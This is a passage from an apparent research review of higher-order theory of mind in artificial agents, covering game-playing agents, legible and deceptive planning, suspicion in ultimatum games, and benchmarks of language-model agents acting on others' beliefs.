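The fallback has a limit, because an agent has no prediction for an opponent of its own order or higher. This also helps explain why third order earns so little. When an order-3 agent plays an order-2 agent, both adapt, and the match tends to go like this:

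1. Both start at order 0. Each finds that its order-1 predictions are correct, so both begin to play at order 1.
2. Now the order-2 predictions are correct, so both begin to play at order 2.
3. The order-2 agent can no longer predict its opponent. It loses confidence in its higher-order predictions and goes back to order 0.
4. The order-3 agent switches to order 1 to exploit this. The order-2 agent can predict an order-1 opponent, so it regains confidence in its order-2 predictions and changes its play again.

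The order-2 agent never settles on a correct model of its opponent, but its constant switching makes it hard to exploit.

### Trading chips in Colored Trails

In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) tested the agents in Colored Trails, a board game where trading can benefit both sides.

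Three players start at the centre of a 5×5 board of coloured tiles. Each has four coloured chips and a goal tile. To step onto a tile, a player hands in a chip of the same colour. A player earns 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each tile short of it, and earns 5 for each unused chip.

Two of the players are bidders. Each proposes a swap of chips to the third player, the responder, without knowing what the other bidder will propose. The responder accepts whichever offer raises her score more, chooses at random if they are equal, and rejects both if neither helps her. Everyone can see the board, the chips and the goals, so the bidders know each other's preferences and are uncertain only about each other's reasoning.

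The paper's running example has two bidders, here called Alan and Carl, and a responder, here called Rose. With his own chips, Alan would finish three tiles short with three chips left and score −15.

At order 0, Alan judges offers by how often responders have accepted them in the past. Two offers would each raise his score by 70 points, and he gives each a 12.3% chance of acceptance, so he expects to gain 8.61 points from either and picks one at random. He doesn't consider that Rose would refuse one of them because it would lower her score by 10 points, while the other would raise it by 55.

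At order 1, Carl predicts that Alan will choose between those two offers at random. If Carl also offers Rose 55 points, he gains 75 when she accepts. She will certainly accept if Alan makes the bad offer, and will accept half the time if Alan makes the good one, so Carl's chance is 75% and his expected gain is 56.25 points. If he offers her 60 points, he gains only 70 but she is certain to accept, so he offers 60.

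At order 2, Alan predicts that Carl will offer 60, so Alan's own offer of 55 would lose. If he matches Carl's offer, he has a 50% chance of gaining 65, an expected gain of 32.5. If he outbids Carl by giving Rose another chip, he can no longer reach his goal and gains only 5, so he matches Carl's offer.

When bidders update their confidence in this game, they give an incorrect prediction partial credit, depending on how good the actual offer would have looked to the simulated bidder. If Carl unexpectedly offered 55, the simulated Carl would value that offer at 56.25, about 80% of the 70 he expected from his best offer. Alan's confidence in order 2 would move toward 0.8 instead of toward zero.

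### Familiar and unfamiliar boards

The researchers varied how much changed from one game to the next. Each result below is the average gain in one final game over 5,000 runs. A bidder gains nothing when the responder trades with the other bidder, so the averages are much lower than the gains in the example.

When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, two order-0 bidders gained about 15 points each. An order-1 bidder gained 16.8 against an order-0 rival, and higher-order bidders gained no more. Second-order theory of mind helped only when the rival also used theory of mind. In those cases third-order theory of mind added a further advantage, though it added little in the guessing games. Fourth-order theory of mind added no significant advantage.

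The responder benefited most from the bidders' higher-order reasoning. Her average gain rose from 21.4 points with two order-0 bidders to 28.1 with two order-2 bidders, because they competed by offering her more. The order-2 bidders gained 14.4 points each, slightly less than the order-0 bidders, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Each bidder had an incentive to reason more deeply than its rival, but neither did better when both reasoned more deeply.

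When the board, chips and goals all changed every game, order-0 bidders gained nothing. An order-0 bidder keeps a separate record for each colouring of the board, and there are 5²⁵ (about 300 quadrillion) of them. Since it almost never sees the same board twice, it still believes that the responder will accept anything, and asks for all the responder's chips. An order-1 bidder gained 22.0 against an order-0 rival, because it can work out what a responder wants on a board it has never seen.

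Despite the paper's title, unpredictability mainly increased the value of first-order theory of mind. Second and third order also helped on unfamiliar boards, but much less. Unpredictability could still make second order more useful indirectly. If bidders without theory of mind gain nothing, the remaining rivals probably use it, and those are the rivals against whom second order helps.

The confidence mechanism probably had little effect on these results. All confidences started at 1, the opposite of the guessing games, but the agents played 1,000 practice games before the one that counted, so bidders that initially overestimated their rivals had plenty of time to adjust.

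### Would other games or learning rules change the results?

The payoffs depend partly on the design of the order-0 agent. In the changing version of Colored Trails, this agent cannot carry anything over from one board to the next. A slightly better learner, still without theory of mind, could notice that responders on every board refuse to give up all their chips. The order-1 bidder also has the responder's decision rule built in, and the rule is always right. The 22-point gap therefore measures the combined value of theory of mind and the ability to generalize.

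Memory may also explain the advantage of higher-order agents, because each extra order requires the agent to store another set of beliefs. De Weerd and Verheij tested this in *The Advantage of Higher-Order Theory of Mind* by giving an order-0 agent more memory than an order-2 agent in Limited Bidding. The order-0 agent used the memory to remember its own last move in each situation. It still lost by an average of 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, even though the order-2 agent's model of it was wrong. The matches lasted only 50 games, which may have been too few for the larger memory to help. In rock-paper-scissors, de Weerd and colleagues found that extra memory seemed to help more than theory of mind.

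The competitive games also favour agents that look for patterns. A player who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against an opponent of any order. The higher-order agents do better when their opponents try to win by learning, because learning makes those opponents predictable. De Weerd and colleagues expect theory of mind to offer little advantage in a game with a stable best strategy that players can follow.

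First- and second-order theory of mind gave clear gains in several games, over a wide range of learning speeds, and whether agents always chose the best-looking move or chose with some randomness. The limit at second order is less general. In the guessing games, it arises partly because the opponent tends to fall back to order 0, and in Colored Trails, agents still benefited from third-order theory of mind.

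In an earlier version of Colored Trails, two players alternated offers on the same board, and scores did not rise with each higher order of theory of mind. De Weerd and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra chances to learn when the board stays the same.

### People playing against the agents

In *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge had 16 students play the Mod game against artificial agents. Each player chooses a number from 1 to 24 and scores a point if it immediately follows the other player's number, with 1 following 24.

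Each student played 40 rounds against each of four opponents, in two blocks of 20. Random guessing would win about 0.8 rounds out of 20. Three opponents each had a fixed order, which the researchers told the students. The fourth switched at random between orders 1, 2 and 3 every round, and the students did not know its order. The researchers then estimated which of eight strategies best explained the students' choices.

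| Opponent | Student's median wins out of 20 | Agent's median wins out of 20 | Student's average time per move | Strategies that best fit the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 16 | 0 | 3.7 seconds | Order 2 (26%), order 1 (22%) |
| Order 2 | 5 | 3 | 5.7 seconds | Orders 1, 2 and 3 |
| Order 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.7 seconds | Order 3 (23%), order 4 (21%) |
| Random order | 1 | 1 | 4.8 seconds | Simple reactions to the last round |

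The students seemed to reason more deeply against higher-order agents, and those whose play fit a higher order tended to score better. Longer thinking times are also consistent with deeper reasoning. But an even split among eight strategies would give each 12.5%, so the leading strategies describe only a minority of the students.

A simpler explanation also fits the games against the order-1 agent. Suppose the agent has just played 23 and the student has won with 24. The agent expects the student to play 24 again, so it plays 1, and the student wins by playing 2. From then on, the student can win every round by adding 2 to their own last number. All 16 students added 2 more often than any other amount.

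The confidence mechanism could not help the agent here because order 0 and order 1 led to the same move. When the order-1 prediction kept failing, the agent fell back to order 0 and still played one above the student's last number.

The researchers tested a strategy of adding a fixed amount, but it fitted poorly because it treated any departure from the pattern as a random choice among the other numbers, when students usually chose a number nearby. A version that allowed for near misses might have fitted much better. Veltman and colleagues also note that the circle may encourage people to think in steps instead of numbers. An order-0 player who predicts the opponent's next step can look like an order-1 player who predicts numbers, so the estimated orders may be too high.

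Some other evidence of higher-order reasoning in the Mod game comes from groups of players, whose choices tend to move around the circle in cycles. De Weerd and Verheij (2014), in *Theory of Mind in the Mod Game*, found that higher orders of theory of mind can explain these cycles. In *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents*, Veltman and colleagues looked for the same ability in matching pennies, which has only two moves, and report that many people relied on simpler strategies. They suggest that the players had too little time, at 1.3 seconds per move, or that two options reveal too little about how an opponent is reasoning.

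The students in the Mod game had also read about orders of theory of mind and usually knew their opponent's order, which may have prompted them to reason more deeply. In the alternating-offers version of Colored Trails, people did not know how sophisticated their software partner was, but within a few rounds their offers looked more like second-order reasoning when the partner used second-order theory of mind.

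## Choosing actions for what an observer will infer

The far-sighted trustees in the trust game returned money partly to influence what investors believed about them. More generally, a planner that knows someone is watching can simulate an observer inferring its goal, predict what that observer would conclude from each move, and choose its moves partly on that basis. A robot can use this to make its goal obvious to a colleague, and a customer can use it to hide her tastes from a seller.

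### Making a goal easy to recognize

A plan is legible if someone watching can tell its goal early on. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* describes a way to produce such plans with ordinary planning software. An observer needs first-order theory of mind to attribute a goal to a robot, and the robot needs second-order theory of mind to plan around that attribution.

The simulated observer assumes that the robot avoids waste. For each possible goal g, it compares two costs:

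R(g) = (cost of the cheapest plan for g) / (cost of the cheapest plan for g that includes the actions seen so far)

R is 1 if the actions fit a cheapest plan for g, and it falls as they lead further out of the way. The observer turns these ratios into probabilities:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) · e^(R(g)/τ)

P(g) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. With a smaller τ, the observer draws firmer conclusions from the same detour.

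Suppose a robot on a grid is heading for room A, and the observer thinks it could equally be heading for room B. A corridor runs eight steps north to a junction, with A two steps to the left and B two steps to the right, so each room is ten steps away. A second corridor reaches A from the other side, by going three steps west, eight north and one east, which makes twelve. With τ = 0.1, the observer's probability for A develops like this:

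| Steps taken | North corridor: R for A and B | Probability of A | West corridor: R for A and B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | 0.83, 0.83 | 50% |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 50% | 0.83, 0.71 | 77% |
| 3 to 8 | 1, 1 | 50% | 0.83, 0.63 | 89% |
| 9 | 1, 0.83 | 84% | 0.83, 0.63 | 89% |
| 10 | 1, 0.71 | 95% | 0.83, 0.63 | 89% |
| 11 and 12 | – | – | 0.83, 0.63 | 89% |

The longer, western route reveals the goal by the third step instead of the ninth. However, the observer ends up slightly less sure of the goal, because this route is not an efficient way to reach either room.

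To choose between such routes, the robot asks an ordinary planner for many different plans that reach its true goal. It scores each one by how close the observer's probabilities come to certainty about that goal, averaged over all the steps, and picks the plan with the highest value of

legibility − γ · cost

where γ sets how much the robot cares about efficiency. The paper measures closeness with cross-entropy. If the average probability of A stands in for it, the north corridor scores 0.58 and the west corridor 0.85, so the robot accepts the two extra steps as long as γ is below about 0.13.

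The robot calculates a plan's cost using its own model of the task, and the plan's legibility using the model it attributes to the observer. In the paper's example, a scout robot searches a dangerous building while a commander outside follows its position on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot knows where the obstacles are but judges legibility by the commander's map, so it crosses some obstacles to keep away from rooms it is not heading for.

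The researchers tested the method on nine standard planning problems, such as logistics and stacking blocks, with ten random versions of each and four candidate goals. These are the averages when the robot chose among 200 plans, compared with the cheapest plan:

| γ | Legibility | Plan length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 times | 2.09 times |
| 0.01 | 1.16 times | 1.36 times |
| 0.1 | 1.01 times | The same |

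The extra length needed to make a plan more legible varied widely between tasks. When the observer saw every action and γ was 0, a 43% gain in legibility in a kitchen task made the plan 26% longer, whereas in the blocks task the legibility score rose 2.4 times and the plan became 6.2 times as long. In some tasks the robot could keep raising its score by repeating a loop of actions, so the cost term is necessary. In the intrusion detection task, the lowest-cost plan was already as legible as any other the planner found.

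No people took part in these tests. The observer that scored the plans was the same one the robot had planned for, so the tests did not measure whether a person would recognize the goals any sooner.

They also leave out what happens when the robot's model of the observer is wrong. Suppose the commander in the grid example thinks the robot might be going to a storeroom, ten steps away along the west corridor, and the robot does not know this. If the robot takes the west corridor to make its goal clear, it will accidentally mislead the commander, who from the third step to the tenth would give the storeroom a probability of 82% and room A only 16%. If the robot took the north corridor instead, the commander would give the storeroom only about 9% as far as the junction, and would end up 80% sure of room A.

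### Hiding a preference from a seller

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) studied a planner with the opposite interest. A buyer enters a shop with an apple at one end and an orange at the other. She walks to one of them and eats it. The seller, who knows the distances but not her tastes, sees her choice and sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then has to buy one.

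If r is how much she likes a fruit, d the distance she walks to it and m its price, the payoffs are

buyer: r(first fruit) − d(first fruit) + r(second fruit) − m(second fruit)

seller: m(second fruit)

The two preferences add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices. The seller initially thinks every preference from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The paper numbers its agents from −1, so its levels −1 to 3 are orders 0 to 4 here. The worked figures below leave out the randomness the model adds to the buyer's choices.

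The order-0 buyer is honest. She takes whichever fruit is worth more to her after subtracting the distance she must walk to it. Because her likings for the two fruits sum to 10, and so do their distances, she takes the apple whenever her liking for it is greater than its distance.

**Order 1: a seller who believes her.** If she walks eight steps for an apple, he infers that it is worth at least 8 to her and charges just under 8.

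**An order-2 buyer misleads him.** Suppose she values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, and the orange is nine steps away while the apple is only one.

| First choice | Value now | What the seller infers | Price of the orange | Value of buying it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 | The orange is worth over 9 to her | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Apple | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | The orange is worth under 9 to her | About 5 | About 4.5 | About 4 |

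To get a cheaper orange, an order-2 buyer eats an apple she hardly likes. In the simulations, these buyers always took the apple when it was within about two steps, whatever their tastes. At longer distances, they misled the seller more subtly. With the apple seven steps away, they were more likely than not to take it only if they valued it at about 7.5 or more, rather than 7, so the seller underestimated how much they liked it.

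The order-3 seller is sceptical. He knows that every buyer takes a nearby apple, so he learns nothing from seeing a buyer take one and prices the two fruits alike. As the apple gets further away, the buyer has to go further to bluff, and the seller raises its price, but by less than the extra distance. Once the apple is further away than the other fruit, he treats her choosing it as very strong evidence that she likes it.

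Being sceptical does not help the seller learn the preference the buyer has hidden. In the example, he would still charge about 5 for the orange because he cannot tell whether the buyer loves oranges or apples.

The order-4 buyer expects the seller to be sceptical. She mostly acts like the order-2 buyer, because otherwise the seller would overcharge her for her favourite fruit, and she manages only small deceptions when the fruits are about equally far away. The gains from extra orders shrink here, much as they did in the guessing games of de Weerd and colleagues.

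Alon and colleagues gave these agents only their payoffs and a model of each other, and did not program them to deceive or distrust. The researchers point out that theory of mind leads to deception here because the agents' interests conflict. The scout robot runs the same kind of simulation, but its actions become easier to interpret because it benefits from being understood.

### Measuring what a choice gives away

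The researchers used three measures from information theory to follow the deception.

The mutual information between the buyer's preferences and her first choice measures how much an observer can learn about those preferences from the choice. Without randomness, an honest buyer's choice carries 1 bit when the fruits are equally far away. With the apple one step away, it carries 0.47 bits, because nine in ten buyers would take the apple. An order-2 buyer always takes it, so her choice carries no information.

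The second measure is how much the buyer's choice changes the seller's beliefs, calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between his beliefs before and after it. If an order-1 seller sees a buyer walk eight steps for an apple, he narrows his estimate of her preference from between 0 and 10 to between 8 and 10, a divergence of 2.3 bits. The divergence is zero for a sceptical seller who sees her take a nearby apple.

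The same kind of divergence measures how badly the seller misjudges the buyer, by comparing how he thinks she chooses with how she actually does. It was large for an order-1 seller facing an order-2 buyer, and much smaller for an order-3 seller facing an order-4 buyer.

All these agents assume that the other agent is exactly one order below them. When that assumption is wrong, deception can fail. If the seller in the example ignores what the buyer does and always charges 5, the buyer's bluff earns her 4, when the honest choice would have earned her 5.

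Suspicion can also cost the seller money. Suppose an honest buyer who values the apple at 7.2 walks seven steps for it. An order-1 seller charges 7, and she pays. An order-3 seller assumes she would not have walked that far unless she valued it at 7.5 or more, so he charges 7.5 for the apple and 2.5 for the orange. She buys the orange, and he earns 2.5 instead of 7.

### Too much suspicion

The shop closes after one sale, so a seller never faces later consequences for his mistake. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, studied an ultimatum game played over twelve rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver part of 1 unit of money. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares, and if it refuses, neither gets anything.

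The simplest senders, order 0, are either random or responsive. Random senders make random offers. Responsive senders start by offering nothing, then raise the next offer after a refusal, up to a fixed limit, and lower it after an acceptance. An order-1 receiver can usually tell them apart from the first offer. It refuses low offers from a responsive sender to push them up, but accepts almost anything from a random one because refusing would not affect later offers.

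An order-2 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer of 0.1 to 0.4, which a responsive sender would rarely make, and then offers as little as it can get away with. The receiver does not detect the pretense, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of identical low offers as any other particular sequence.

An order-3 receiver recognizes the sender's pretense. It pretends to be harder to satisfy than it is, and gets better offers than an order-1 receiver would. But it has no model of a sender that simply responds to refusals. When it meets one, the low opening offers don't fit the deceptive sender it expects, so it concludes that the offers are random and accepts most of them. The sender therefore has no reason to raise its offers. The receiver could discover its mistake by refusing an offer, but it never tries this. It also needs about five rounds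 to recognize a sender that really is random, compared with two for the order-1 receiver.

The researchers offer this as a possible mechanism for paranoia, in which people read too much strategy into simple behaviour. It matches paranoia only loosely, since the receiver that loses most ends up believing it faces a random sender that it cannot influence, which is closer to helplessness than to a belief in malice. They also tested making all the non-random agents' choices much noisier. The order-3 receiver then mistook random offers for the clumsy play of a well-meaning sender, so unpredictability alone did not make it suspicious. Alon and colleagues propose testing people who are prone to paranoia on the same game, but have so far reported only simulations.

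Much of the trouble comes from requiring each agent to assume the other is one order below it. De Weerd and colleagues' agents keep a prediction for every lower order, so they could have switched to a simpler explanation. The researchers suggest a similar remedy, which would require more computation.

### Noticing that no model fits

An agent can also be too shallow, like the order-1 receiver that the pretend-random sender exploits. The alarm in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, introduced earlier, protects such an agent with two checks after each round:

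1. **Are the offers typical?** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each kind of sender it knows and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. If the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, that kind of sender fails the check.
2. **Is the reward typical?** The receiver compares its total earnings with what it would have earned in 200 simulated games against each kind of sender.

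The receiver permanently rules out any kind of sender that fails either check. When none is left, it refuses every further offer, and both players lose everything they could still have earned. An order-2 sender can predict this, so it has to vary its offers and make some generous to keep the game going. In one set of simulations, this cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

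A fairer split did not always leave the receiver better off. Without the alarm, the receiver earned about 0.1 per round. Against the less greedy of two deceptive senders, the best alarm settings doubled this, while others cut it by more than half. Against the greedier sender, the receiver earned less than 0.1 under all but the most lenient settings, although the sender lost a lot too.

The alarm also goes off for honest partners. When the sender really was random, even lenient settings lowered the receiver's average from an expected 0.5 to about 0.4, and the strictest settings almost always ended the game by mistake. Tolerating too little deviation from what it expects can therefore make an agent unreasonably suspicious, even without deep nesting.

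### People who plan misleading traces

*Leave a trace* (Teo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people plan around an observer in this way. Participants saw floor plans of shared flats and drew a resident's path to the fridge and back. For fifty participants, the resident was just fetching a snack. For another fifty, the resident was stealing a flatmate's snack and did not want to be found out, and these participants knew that the thief would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back.

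The researchers' model of the thief chooses paths with a low value of

w · path length + (1 − w) · probability that a detective accuses the thief

This is close to the legible robot's formula with the sign of the clarity term reversed. The simulated detective is order 1 and assumes everyone takes short paths, so an order-2 thief gains by passing near the other suspect's room.

People's return paths were about 2 steps longer when they were stealing, while their paths to the fridge, on which no crumbs could fall, hardly changed in length. This is good evidence that they were thinking about the traces and not just wandering. The model's detour was larger, at 4.5 steps. However, the instructions told people to avoid leaving obvious evidence, so the experiment does not show how readily they would think of doing so themselves.

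Another hundred people played detective, judging from where the crumbs lay which of two residents had taken the snack. Half of them knew the culprit had tried to avoid suspicion, and their answers were about 10 points closer to "uncertain" on a scale that ran 50 points in each direction. An order-3 detective should become less certain in this way, and the recursive model's predictions correlated with these people's average judgments at 0.93.

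But a formula using only four distances, from each resident to the fridge and to the crumbs, reached 0.95 and fitted better even after a penalty for its extra parameters. A model in which suspects took random paths did about as well as the recursive one. The detectives may therefore have judged mainly by who lived closer to the crumbs, with less confidence when they expected a trick. Teo and colleagues suggest changing the layouts so that distance is a poorer clue, which would help distinguish the explanations.

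## Language-model agents that plan around other agents

Most of the artificial agents described so far had program settings for the order of theory of mind and the planning horizon. An agent built on a language model usually has neither. It reads a description of the situation and writes text about what to do, and other software carries out its commands.

Language models can often say what a character in a story believes. To plan around other agents, a model also has to use their beliefs when it chooses a move, even if nobody asks about them. Researchers call the ability to answer questions about beliefs literal theory of mind, and the ability to act on those beliefs functional theory of mind.

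### Household tasks with private knowledge

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two abilities using 300 tasks. In most tasks, two or three agents move objects and open or close furniture in a simulated house. Some rooms are off limits to some agents, and each agent can send only a few messages. Agents also receive private facts, such as which cabinet an object belongs in, but no instructions on whom to tell.

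In one task, three agents had to put a picture frame in the right kitchen cabinet. The first agent knew which cabinet was right but could not enter the kitchen. The second knew where the frame was but could not enter that room. It asked the third to fetch the frame and guessed the wrong cabinet. The first agent spent 15 turns on other parts of the task before it named the right cabinet, and by then the episode was almost over. To succeed, the first agent needed to realize early that its partners did not know the right cabinet and might guess.

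Each task's goal is a formula that combines physical facts with statements about knowledge, where K_a(φ) means that agent a knows φ. The nesting depth is the number of K's inside one another, which is one more than the order of theory of mind as defined here.

| Depth | Formula | Example | Order | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K_a(φ) | A knows that the bowl is on the table | 0 | 112 |
| 2 | K_a(K_b(φ)) | A knows that B knows this | 1 | 79 |
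| 3 | K_a(K_b(K_c(φ))) | A knows that B knows that C knows this | 2 | 109 |

A language-model agent writes each task, starting with the formula. A program counts the nesting depth and rejects the task if it differs from the depth requested. Two other models judge the task's quality, and test agents then attempt it with every private fact revealed to everyone. If they still fail, the task is dropped, so failures in the real version should come from missing knowledge rather than trouble finding or moving objects. A manual check found that 49 of 50 tasks had the stated depth.

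However, an agent team completes a task as soon as the physical part of the formula is true. The part about knowledge is used only for questions that the agents answer at the end. A task can therefore have depth 3 even if the agents can complete it without reasoning to that depth about what others know.

### Answering questions and completing tasks

The researchers divided the tasks into a standard set and a hard set. They tested seven models, running each task three times. The error margins they report correspond to 40 tasks per set for each model. These are the average percentages per run:

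| Model | Standard: completed | Standard: answered | Hard: completed | Hard: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

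On the hard set, the models answered 45% of the belief questions but completed only 5% of the tasks, and no model completed any task in all three runs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what their partners know but cannot reliably use it.

The standard set supports this conclusion less well. Its two averages are almost equal, and both Gemini models did better at completing tasks than at answering questions. The gap appears only in the hard set, which the researchers made by showing the task writer more examples of tasks that models had failed to complete. This selection may have created part of the gap. The two scores also measure different things, since one mistake by any agent can cause a task of about 19 turns to fail. The last three models in the table had some missing runs, which counted as failures.

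Juneja and colleagues plot completion rates by depth but do not give the numerical values. They report that the models were unreliable at every depth and that deeper nesting does not explain why the hard tasks are difficult. If the models already fail at depth 1, nesting cannot be their only problem.

The failures give better evidence about what goes wrong. The researchers examined 40 and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In eight cases, an agent did its part but never made sure the teammate who needed to know found out. In seven, an agent shared a crucial fact too late. In others, agents wasted messages or asked partners to act in rooms those partners could not enter. When the researchers allowed the private facts to include advice on whom to tell, the average completion rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. This suggests the agents could often carry out a plan for sharing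 information but had trouble coming up with one.

The project has not published scores for models released since then. A different test of acting on beliefs produced more favourable results. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues had models make a character believe something without talking the character into it in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026). The models moved objects and sent characters to different rooms to control which events they saw. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though it did less well when the context changed.

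In their tasks, Slater and colleagues tell the model which belief to produce, and the characters go where the model sends them. In the household tasks, each agent has to notice for itself that a partner's knowledge matters, while the partners make their own plans.

### Choosing how deeply to model others

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists three possible explanations for why models are better at answering questions about others' beliefs than at acting on those beliefs. Models may lack the ability, they may have it but use it only when prompted, or they may represent others' beliefs without using them to choose actions. The survey finds some support for the second explanation, because prompting a model to reason about its partner before moving has improved its play. It suggests that models may apply theory of mind only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem.

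Wagner and colleagues make a related argument about testing language models. They divide theory of mind into choosing how deeply to model other agents and then reasoning correctly at that depth. A language model can fail by modelling other minds unnecessarily, by modelling them too shallowly, or by reasoning badly at the right depth, and a wrong answer alone does not show which error occurred.

Wagner and colleagues examined what existing tests measure by taking questions from two of them, HiToM and FANToM, and asking models which order of theory of mind each question required. GPT-3.5-turbo struggled, GPT-4o-mini did well and GPT-4o was nearly perfect. The wording tends to reveal the order, as in "Where does Bob think Ann thinks the key is?" They conclude that such tests leave out the first step, choosing an order. This is good evidence about the tests, but it does not show how well models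 choose an order when the wording doesn't suggest one.

On the second step, current models can do extremely well with the right procedure. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, describe a method called RecToM that builds one character's view of a story inside another's. Suppose Ann and Bob both see a key in a drawer. Bob leaves, and Ann moves the key to a box. To answer the question about what Bob thinks Ann thinks, the method works like this:

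1. It turns the story into a list of events and records where everything is after each one. The key ends up in the box.
2. It removes what Bob could not see and assumes that his earlier beliefs persist. In Bob's version, the key stays in the drawer.
3. It builds Ann's view from Bob's version instead of the full story. In this view, Ann still sees the key in the drawer.
4. It answers the plain question "Where is the key?" from the last version. The answer is the drawer, although Ann knows that the key is in the box.

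With GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, RecToM answered every HiToM question correctly, including fourth-order questions. But each question lists the characters to work through, and the benchmark gives rules for who can see what. Lei and colleagues tested only question answering, so the agents never had to decide whose view to consider before acting.

Models do worse when a question about a character's behaviour depends on what the character knows but does not mention that knowledge. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tested whether models could predict a character's next action from what the character knew, or notice when a character knew something they could not have learned. Most leading models at the time scored close to chance.

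An agent can handle the first step by choosing its order of theory of mind from experience, as the agents of de Weerd and colleagues and the adaptive agent of Mu and colleagues do. These agents need repeated encounters, but an agent in the household tasks has to decide what to tell its partners before it has seen them fail.

### Writing hypotheses and testing them

Another approach is to build a planning loop around the language model, so that it has to make predictions about the others before acting. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, did this mainly with GPT-4. In one of their games, two players walk around a map collecting resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors, and then confront each other. The prompts explain the rules but not the opponent's strategy. The agent plans as follows:

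1. It records what it has seen, including the moves and rewards from earlier encounters.
2. The language model writes a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, such as "she plays whatever beats my last move". It can improve on earlier hypotheses that predicted well.
3. For the new hypothesis and up to five old ones, the model separately predicts the opponent's next move.
4. After the encounter, the program compares each prediction with the actual move and updates the value of the hypothesis.
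5. The model plans from the hypothesis with the highest value above a threshold. If none is above it, the model uses the newest hypothesis.
6. The model breaks the plan into smaller goals, and ordinary route-finding software moves the agent.

The value V of a hypothesis changes according to

V′ = V + 0.3 · (r − V)

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The threshold is 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass it, rising to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23. Even a hypothesis with the maximum value of 1 would fall to 0.4, so a single mistake always takes it below the threshold, and it needs at least two more correct predictions to return.

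The order of theory of mind in this loop depends on the content of the agent's hypothesis about its opponent. One scripted opponent played the best response to the agent's last move, which makes it order 0, so first-order theory of mind is enough to beat it. The hypotheses predict the opponent's behaviour only in the next encounter, so the agent does not simulate a long exchange.

The researchers tested the agent in 30 scenarios across four games. In the two-player version of rock-paper-scissors, it beat the other language-model agents and two reinforcement-learning systems in all nine scenarios. In a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best together by cooperating but each gains by defecting, one of the reinforcement-learning systems earned more overall than the agent. The agent often found good hypotheses there but wasted time crossing the map for resources it could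 have picked up nearby.

Cross and colleagues also removed parts of the design, using rock-paper-scissors and five episodes per condition:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| One prompt for all the reasoning, no testing of hypotheses | Did worse than separate prompts |
| Separate prompts, no testing | Did worse than the versions with testing |
| Separate prompts and testing | Average reward above 10 in every scenario |
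| Full version, which also refines old hypotheses | Above 10 in every scenario and especially strong against the best-response opponent |
| Testing and refinement without prompts about the opponent's mind | Strong against adaptive opponents, weak against fixed ones |

Without testing, GPT-4 sometimes found the right hypothesis, but not consistently. Keeping a few old hypotheses helped a lot, but keeping more than three added little, and keeping more than five may have hurt. With testing, each round of reasoning takes eight calls to the language model until a hypothesis passes the threshold, and two after that.

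Rewards were near zero or negative before a hypothesis passed the threshold and consistently high afterwards. This comparison is weaker evidence than the ablations, because a stretch of predictable play by the opponent both raises a hypothesis's value and makes the game easier to win.

Later systems still use an explicit opponent model but build it differently. The agents in *PillagerBench* (2025), a team contest in the video game Minecraft, revise a written description of the other team's tactics after each episode, using that team's chat log. *SOM* (2026) has the language model construct a diagram of what causes the opponent's decisions, then predict a move from it.

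*SAGE* (2026) combines written hypotheses with probabilities for several types of opponent. It plays Goofspiel, a game in which both players bid cards for prizes and can use each card only once. In one example, it estimated a 79.6% probability that its opponent was the type that bids the value of the prize. The prize was worth 3, so SAGE bid 4, the lowest card that would beat a bid of 3, and saved its 5 for a later prize. A strategy that ignored the opponent's habits would most often have bid 1.

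### Whether wrong hypotheses last

The threshold in Hypothetical Minds removes hypotheses that predict badly, but it cannot remove those that predict correctly for the wrong reason, like the false beliefs that went unnoticed at the vending machines. A hypothesis can also lead the agent to behave in a way that makes the hypothesis look true.

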